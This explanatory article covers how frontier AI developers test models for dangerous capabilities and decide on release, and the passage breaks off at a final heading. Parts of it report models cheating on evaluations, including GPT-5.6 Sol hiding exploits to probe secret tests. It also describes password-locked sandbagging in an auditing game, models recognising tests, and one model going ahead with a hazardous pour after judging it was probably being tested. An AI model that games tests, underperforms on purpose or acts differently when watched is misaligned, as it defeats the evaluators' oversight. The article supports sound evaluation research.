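# Repeated evaluation of AI capabilities and decisions about deployment

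## How testing and release decisions are connected

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, or that would let the model do serious harm on its own. They usually test for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research without human researchers. The company then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, release it with added protections, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. An evaluation round is one cycle of testing a model, interpreting the results and deciding what to do with it. A new round begins when the company builds a stronger model.

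Developers have to test a general-purpose model to find out what it can do, because training produces abilities that nobody planned and often nobody predicted. Many of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that helps a medical researcher fix a failed virology experiment could give the same help to someone who intends harm.

### Origins in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan that later practice resembles. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few research institutes. Developers were already testing models for bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few tests covered harm on the scale the paper addressed, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

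The plan uses two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers make it try. Propensity evaluations, which Shevlane and colleagues called "alignment evaluations", measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. For biological weapons, a capability evaluation could test whether the model can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory protocol, and a propensity evaluation could test whether it gives that guidance when a stranger with bad intentions asks for it. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Refusals alone are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since a persistent user may find a way around them.

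Company policies followed within months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, the first of its kind from any company according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside review of a later version. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the company's most notable promise was to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general statement of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take other action.

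### One round, step by step

A round starts with a threat model, which specifies a route by which an actor or an AI system could cause harm. "AI and bioweapons" is too vague to test. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the route begins with a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. For biology, the route then has five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The threat model also needs a definition of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It focuses most on "net new" harms, which people could not have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

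Threat models come from domain experts, the historical record and observation of what goes wrong. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind combines foresight about a coming system with monitoring of incidents involving systems already in use.

Next the developer turns the threat model into tasks. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the tasks are stand-ins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice at the large developers that belong to this industry body, covers three common designs:

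- A relative assessment compares the new model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new one scores consistently lower, testing can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment goes after one skill that experts believe attackers lack. If experts think that hands-on laboratory technique is what stops most amateurs, testers check whether the model can get an amateur through a protocol.
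- A threat simulation strings a whole sequence of steps together using safe substitutes. One group of novices attempts it with the model and another with only ordinary online resources.

The difference between those two groups is the uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model than with other tools such as internet search. In a hypothetical trial where 10 of 100 novices finish the sequence with a search engine and 25 of 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model could answer biology questions very well and still produce almost no uplift if its users cannot turn the answers into working procedures.

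Developers choose a design largely based on time and expense. Relative assessments take days, because most can be automated. Bottleneck assessments of a model close to a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, then applying the findings to similar models.

The next step is the test itself, where the main worry is a score that is too low. A model that refuses dangerous questions can look incapable even if it could answer them. Testers therefore use a version that hardly ever refuses, give it the best tools and prompts they have, and sometimes train it further on the skill being tested, a process called elicitation. Because someone may later find a better technique, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers also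 increasingly rely on outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their findings less reliable.

### From ability to harm

A model can do well on all of these tests without making an attack noticeably more likely. Question sets and isolated exercises don't measure, for instance, how hard it is to get dangerous materials or a specialised facility. To estimate risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to pursue an attack, and their chance of success in real conditions.

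In the simplest version one multiplies. Let N be the number of people who might attempt an attack in a year, p the probability that any one of them does, and s the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is N × p × s. A trial with novices gives information about s and almost none about N or p. If a model raises s from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the risk along that route triples. With a hundred attempts a year, the expected number of successes goes from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. With one attempt a decade, it goes from one success in 10,000 years to three. (These figures are invented too. A model might also raise p, by tempting people who would otherwise not have tried.)

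Even for s, the trial can overestimate or underestimate the risk. The organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and supplies, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. But a trial with few participants can miss a real effect, and a slightly different scenario might have revealed one.

In practice, developers use thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Some developers compare novices who use the model with human experts. If the novices still perform well below the experts on the key tasks, these developers conclude that the bottleneck remains. This argument assumes that people well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk, which is itself a judgement about harm. Test results can rule a capability out by showing that the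 model lacks it, or rule it in by showing that the model has it, but many results do neither.

The tests described so far measure the model without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk: filters on questions and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring of use, and protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The release decision should depend on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the developer has accounted for these safeguards. A model that could greatly help a novice cause harm, but has filters that almost nobody gets past, may pose less residual risk than a weaker model with no filters whose weights anyone can download.

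Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk one model adds, given the other models and tools that already exist. Five successive models could each help a would-be attacker only a little more than the one before, yet the fifth could help far more than anything available in 2021. A developer that looked only at marginal risk could approve all five. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's captures the accumulated increase, but it can also count help that people could already get elsewhere as risk from the new model.

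### The possible decisions

Developers have more choices than release or no release.

| Decision | What it would mean in the biological case |
|---|---|
| Release | The model adds little to what a novice can do already, so anyone may use it |
| Release with safeguards | The model might help, so filters block weapons-related answers and monitors look for people trying to get around them |
| Release to selected users | Vetted laboratories get the model and the public does not |
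| Keep internal | Only the company's own staff use the model |
| Gather more data | The developer brings in virologists or commissions a laboratory trial before it decides |
| Delay | Release waits until the filters or the security are good enough |
| Cancel | The developer finds no safeguards that make the residual risk acceptable, and drops the release or the training run |

A developer can combine several of these. Shevlane and colleagues expected safe deployment to be gradual, with a small early release supplying some of the evidence for a wider one. More data can also change a developer's conclusion about a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. It tightened security and ordered more tests, and by 1 September it had concluded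 that the model did reach that level, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Companies commonly separate the people who run the tests from the people who act on the results, so that project deadlines put less pressure on the testers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. The company's leadership makes the final decision. Whoever makes that decision also formally accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.

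Keeping a model internal is still a deployment decision. In internal deployment, the company that built the model uses it, often giving it access to valuable code and computers. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer unable to stop users from getting bioweapons help would have to refrain from deploying the model "including internally". Restricting a model to internal use protects against some threats more than others. A novice terrorist generally needs a public release, so the remaining risks are mainly theft of the weights and the occasional malicious employee. The restriction gives far less protection against a model that can break into computers by itself. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, because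 the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models.

### After the decision

Some evidence about a model appears only after release. Users find new applications and ways of prompting, and the developer may retrain the model or connect it to new tools. An assessment made when a model could only answer questions is of little use once the same model can order supplies over the internet. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep reviewing a deployment for as long as it lasts, and to restrict or end it if the findings were bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues for repeated assessment and adds that the value of evaluation depends on whether the results change deployment decisions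 and safeguards.

Tests become less useful over time. Questions leak into later models' training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Tests also saturate, meaning models score so high that the test can't measure further improvement. Developers then write harder tasks, and they revise the threat model if incidents have shown that it was incomplete.

Weidinger and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. People understand a technology's effects best once it is widely used, but by then it is hard to change. They propose testing at many points, because the model is easier to change after early tests and late tests are more accurate.

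### What repetition is for

Doing this for every model takes expert time and can hold up a release. Two hopes lie behind it.

Repeated testing should improve release decisions. Tests with a wide range of difficulty should show that a line of models is approaching a threshold before it gets there, which gives the developer time to build filters and improve security. METR also expected that writing thresholds down would force companies to work out which protections they needed first. It acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

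The other hope is wider agreement about risk. People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and people who think it is too early to worry could both accept a rule that halts development when tests find dangerous abilities and lets it continue otherwise. Shevlane and colleagues wanted some tests that people with little technical background could follow, to create common knowledge of the risks. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

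In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, but that the hope for consensus had mostly not worked out. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, so the criticism is probably more credible than the praise. It gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

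## What a test result allows one to conclude

A success on a capability evaluation is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a practice computer, it can break into computers of that kind, and no later test will change that. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing prompt. Test results therefore set a lower bound on what the model can do, and it may be able to do a good deal more.

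Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that capability testing will never establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out all of its abilities. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Their main example is a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The
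 original score had understated the model's ability on this test by a factor of twenty.

Few people dispute the asymmetry. Grey and Segerie (2025) reach the same conclusion in their literature review, *Safety by Measurement*, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. There is disagreement about whether future tests could be. Barnett and Thiergart think the limit applies to any method that infers ability from behaviour, while the Singapore document lists better elicitation as a research problem that people might solve.

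Successes need checking too, because models cheat. In hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system while following set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked broke the rules some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. A model that looks up the answer has not demonstrated the skill being tested. Asking it afterwards doesn't help much, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts themselves, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has gone undetected in a published result.

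A genuine success on a test is also limited evidence of what a model can do in the real world. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. The model may do worse in a real attack because of problems the testers left out, or better because it can use methods the test didn't allow.

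### Whether failure implies inability

Developers often argue from failures anyway, since finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the simplest ground for releasing it. An earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), sets out the assumptions behind this argument. Testers must have thought of every important route to harm. Their stand-in tasks must be necessary steps toward the real task, so that a model that fails the stand-in would also fail the real one. Testers must also have elicited the ability well enough.

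Testers can easily overlook whether the harm they are worried about depends on the stand-in task they chose. Suppose a model can't guide a novice through a particular laboratory protocol. If another route to the same pathogen avoids that protocol, the failure is weak evidence of safety, however carefully the testers ran the test. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a task is hard to judge, because models can pick up a missing skill from material that a user puts in the prompt.

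How well these assumptions hold depends on who would do the harm. For misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could find. They have an advantage over members of the public, who have only monitored access, because testers can use models that don't refuse requests and can train them further. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, more plausibly against amateurs than against states, but they doubt that current testing is thorough enough. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Highly skilled attackers may also have little use for a model that is weaker than their own staff, until it makes attacks much cheaper or possible on a new scale.

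For a model that might cause harm on its own, the standard is far higher. With no human attacker to outperform, testers would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, including by routes that no person has considered. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify assuming that testers have done this. So although the failed virology test is fairly good evidence about what a novice could do with the model, it is poor evidence about what the model could do by itself.

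### Whether weaker abilities give warning

Developers also want to know about the next model, which they can't test because it doesn't exist yet. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. As long as the current model lacks the precursor, developers assume they can safely train a somewhat stronger model.

For some pairs of abilities, it is reasonable to expect the precursor to appear before the dangerous ability. A model will almost certainly write simple programs before it writes complicated ones with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for precursors can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the gap between two rounds of testing, so that both appear in the same round. Or the two abilities may arrive together because some third factor produces both. Besides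 training with more computing power, a better elicitation method discovered after the test can also close the gap, by bringing out both abilities on the same day.

Suppose, though, that abilities do arrive in order. Even then, warnings tend to come late, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late. They place all dangers on a single scale and call the model's true level y<sub>t</sub>. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which the model has passed a test. Each stretch of the scale has a test sensitivity r, which is high where testers have many good tests and zero where they have none. The probability that the estimate falls at or below some level y is then

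P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to y<sub>t</sub>.

If r is the same everywhere, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e<sup>−rd</sup>, where d is how far past the threshold it already is. With an invented value of r = 2, the chance is zero for a model exactly at the threshold, 63% for one half a unit past it, and 86% for one a full unit past it. The estimate is below the true value by 1/r on average, or half a unit here. If nobody has written tests for the upper part of the scale, r is zero there and the estimate falls further behind with every new model.

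A developer that wants advance warning therefore has to set its alarm threshold below the dangerous level by at least the usual lag plus the progress it expects before the next round of tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate, which keep the lag small, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how large the lag can become. Their model assumes that dangers arise in order of severity, so it can't be used to test whether precursors come first. It supports precursor testing only if they do, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. The model also doesn't allow for false alarms.

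### How far one result should move an estimate

A failed test can still change how likely it seems that a model has a capability, even though test results give only lower bounds on capability and no guarantees. Anyone can calculate the size of that change from the test's error rates.

Before any testing, experts put the chance that a new model has some dangerous capability at 10%. The test has a miss rate of 30%, meaning that a capable model fails it 30% of the time, and a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that an incapable model passes 5% of the time. Now imagine 1,000 models like this one. A hundred have the capability, and 30 of those fail the test. Nine hundred lack it, and 855 of those fail. So 885 models fail altogether, and 30 of them are dangerous:

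30 / (30 + 855) = 3.4%.

One negative result has cut the estimated probability that the model is capable to about a third of what it was. A positive result would have raised it to 61%, since 70 capable and 45 incapable models pass. The remaining doubt comes from the 5% of incapable models that pass by cheating or through some other false success. Once the testers have read the transcripts and ruled those out, a pass shows that the model has the capability.

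If the model also fails a second test with the same error rates but unrelated flaws, only 9 of the 30 capable models remain among the failures, along with about 812 incapable ones, and the estimate drops to 1.1%. If the second test instead shares the first one's flaw, for example because both cut the model off too early, the same models fail again and the estimate stays at 3.4%, even after ten such tests.

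Most real cases lie between these two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard statistical correction to benchmarks whose questions are variations on a few templates. With 25 variants of each template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 290 unrelated ones.

A test can also be too easy. Suppose that capable models always pass a quiz and incapable ones pass it 80% of the time. Of the 1,000 models, 100 capable and 720 incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is capable from 10% to only 12.2%. A failure would have been much more useful, since it would have ruled out the capability. Anthropic's quick biology tests have left the company in much the same position, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

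### From a probability to a decision

The developer's best choice at 12.2% depends on the stakes, so the example needs more invented numbers. Releasing the model is worth 10. If the model has the capability, releasing it without safeguards causes harm of 100. Safeguards remove 80% of that harm but reduce the value of release by 2. Holding the model back has a value of 0.

Releasing the model without safeguards is then worth 10 − 0.122 × 100 = −2.2, and releasing it with safeguards is worth 10 − 2 − 0.122 × 20 = 5.6. Releasing it with safeguards is therefore the best choice, even though the model is probably harmless.

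The developer could also run one more test. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time in each direction and shares no flaws with the earlier quiz. The result will be negative about 80% of the time, and the estimate will then fall to 1.5%. A positive result will raise it to 56%.

| Chance that the model is capable | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (further test negative) | **8.5** | 7.7 | 0 |
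| 12.2% (no further test) | −2.2 | **5.6** | 0 |
| 56% (further test positive) | −45.6 | −3.1 | **0** |

The best choice is different in each row. The safeguards are no longer worth using after a negative result, and they aren't enough after a positive one. The developer's expected value is 0.80 × 8.5 + 0.20 × 0, or about 6.8, with the test and 5.6 without it. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 1.2, including the cost of any delay. Even a perfect test would be worth only about 3.2.

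Two cut-off points underlie the table. With these stakes, release without safeguards is best if the estimate is below 2.5%, release with safeguards is best between 2.5% and 40%, and holding back is best above 40%. A test can help with this decision only if its result could move the estimate past one of these cut-offs.

Flaws shared between tests can lead a developer to drop safeguards too early. In the earlier example, the chance was 3.4% after one failed test and 1.1% after two unrelated ones, so the second failure would bring it below the cut-off for dropping the safeguards. A developer that repeated the same flawed test and mistook the result for independent evidence would also drop them, although the real chance would still be 3.4%.

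The cut-off for releasing without safeguards depends heavily on how bad the harm would be. If the harm is valued at 10,000 instead of 100, the cut-off falls from 2.5% to 0.025%. With the 30% miss rate from before, a developer starting from a probability of 10% would need six independent negative results in a row to get below it. Ordinary tests can therefore seldom justify leaving the safeguards off for the worst harms, and much of the argument has to be about how well the safeguards work.

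### What makes tests miss abilities

The 30% miss rate is hypothetical, and real miss rates are hard to find. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure finds an ability in a model that is known to have it. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large the errors can be and where they come from.

#### Weak elicitation

The best-documented cause is that testers stop too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and hacking. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may process in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues raised this to between ten and a thousand times the usual limit, made five attempts at each task, and let the models submit new answers.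 In one version the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they had to assess their answers without it.

Scores in hacking, on very hard mathematics problems and on some other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token limits, though extra tokens helped less on others. With large token budgets, newer models scored higher and solved harder tasks, which is more troubling for repeated testing. If a developer keeps the same budget between rounds, its test's miss rate can grow, and a series of scores meant to give early warning will look flatter than it should.

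Whether a tester should tell the model when it has succeeded depends on the threat model. Someone attacking a computer finds out almost at once whether the attack worked, but someone growing a pathogen in a garage may not find out for weeks, if at all.

Larger token budgets don't always improve results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model kept reaching its token limit on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, which suggested that it needed more tokens, but a much larger budget gave it almost no improvement. A failure that persists with a larger budget is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a shortage of tokens no longer explains it. Across the field, elicitation can still make a very large difference. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on certain agentic tasks it mattered much more than which version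 of a model was tested.

Some failures come from the test's own software. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark stopped recording an answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software recorded blanks, and fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Errors of that size are rare. Changing the software that picks the final answer out of a model's response moved one score by almost 80 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. A near-zero score from an otherwise able model is a good reason to read its responses.

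#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find out whether testers would notice, played by two teams from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

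The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activity inside the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

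Training a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This limitation matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the training revealed that.

It is unclear how far the result generalizes. The red team had trained its models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ability that a model conceals for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and a single team did the detection work. The method also needs a correct answer to train on. Barnett and Thiergart had objected a year earlier that testers can't train a model to reveal a new kind of attack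 if no human knows of one. A failure that persists after heavier training is stronger evidence that the ability is absent, although *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could resist the training.

Deliberate underperformance is so far mostly a worry about future models. As of January 2026, AISI had found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's report by the law firm CMS.

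#### Recognising a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if it can tell the test apart from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models, the newest in each company's family scored highest.

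These figures are closer to a ceiling than to a typical rate, because the question itself suggested the idea of a test to the model. Models mention the idea far less often without prompting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers tasks that models can exploit in unintended ways, reports that such remarks were extremely rare. Their frequency understates how often models recognise a test, since a model may do so without writing it down.

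Studies disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models would control a robot safely. Where their reasoning was visible, models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of the tasks that called for a single response and 6% of those that required them to keep steering the robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it had voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference, the test would understate the danger. But this is only a correlation, and overall suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted the task done, and went ahead with a hazardous pour.

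Experiments that intervene directly are a better guide, but their results also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work in which researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. When others altered a model's internal sense of being tested, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

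A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a bigger problem for propensity evaluations than for capability evaluations. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to how it tends to behave. To distort a capability evaluation, the model would also have to underperform deliberately, and there is little evidence that models do this unprompted. Checking a model's written reasoning for either problem is becoming less reliable, because AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

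### Working with imperfect tests

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of this, because an imperfect test is still useful if its error rate is known. Doctors use such tests every day, and in the example, a test that misses 30% of cases still cut the estimate from 10% to 3.4%. A single failure would justify release without safeguards only if the miss rate were below about 22%. At a miss rate of 60% the estimate would fall only to 6.6%, and at 90% it would barely change. A developer that publishes "the model failed" without a miss rate omits the number readers most need to interpret the result.

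Kaur makes this case in detail, mostly for tests that count harmful answers. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were one in 100, it would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts only about 0.5% of the time, so that result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the same result would occur 59% of the time, so it is weak evidence against that rate. The same test can therefore be adequate for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones, and the developer can work this out before running it.

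Testing by a skilled team is sometimes a better remedy than adding prompts. Kaur considers a team whose attacks would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt by that team divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark aimed at a harm that appears once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt provides no evidence about which kind it is, so Kaur objects to reports that give only the success rate of attacks.

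Testers can measure a miss rate with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. They run the whole procedure on it and count how often they find the ability. The sandbagging contest worked much like this, and showed that a competent team could miss a great deal in 160 hours. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also treats evaluations as partial evidence, and proposes combining them with other information in a network of linked probabilities.

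Barnett and Thiergart think developers should run evaluations even when the assumptions behind them are shaky, but they oppose calling a model safe based on those evaluations. In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that regulators require developers to publish each assumption with its justification, have outside experts review the list, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

The two positions differ on whether anyone can know the error rate. When testing whether a model can help novices, testers can build a reasonable positive control, for example by training a model on the relevant expert knowledge, and then measure how often their tests miss the ability. No control exists for the first model with an entirely new ability. Even where a control exists, the measured miss rate will be too low if the real model recognises tests and holds back while the control doesn't. Kaur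 concedes this last point, and for very rare harms advises developers to state that clean results can't establish safety at any practical scale of testing, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

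## Repeating the same tests on successive models

A fixed set of tasks lets testers compare models even when nobody knows the test's miss rate. If the tasks are too easy or too unlike a real attack, that flaw affects every model's score, so much of the error cancels out when testers compare scores. Suppose one model answers 20% of a set of biology questions correctly and its successor, with the same tools and the same time, answers 60%. The successor is almost certainly better at questions of that kind, but testers are still nearly as uncertain as before about how dangerous either model is.

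The errors cancel only while everything except the model stays the same. In practice, testers change tools and raise token limits, questions leak into training data, and some models cheat more than others. Eventually models solve nearly every question, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. METR has run into most of these problems in measuring the length of tasks that models can handle.

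### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page the group updates as it tests new models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

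The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that links the chance of success p to the human time t, which one can write as

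p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented β of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks. The same model's 80% horizon would be about 1.2 hours.

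These time horizons are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get an error range, METR redraws the data at random many times (task families, then tasks, then attempts) and refits the curve each time. The ranges have become very wide:

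| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tracks METR's published data. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

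The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. According to the same essay, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks have measured human times; the others have estimates. METR had just expanded the suite from 170 tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger version as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

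METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but it does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

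METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a model that follows it, but an evaluator who does so would miss a model that jumped ahead of the trend, and detecting such jumps is a large part of the reason for testing every model.

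### Leaving room for better models

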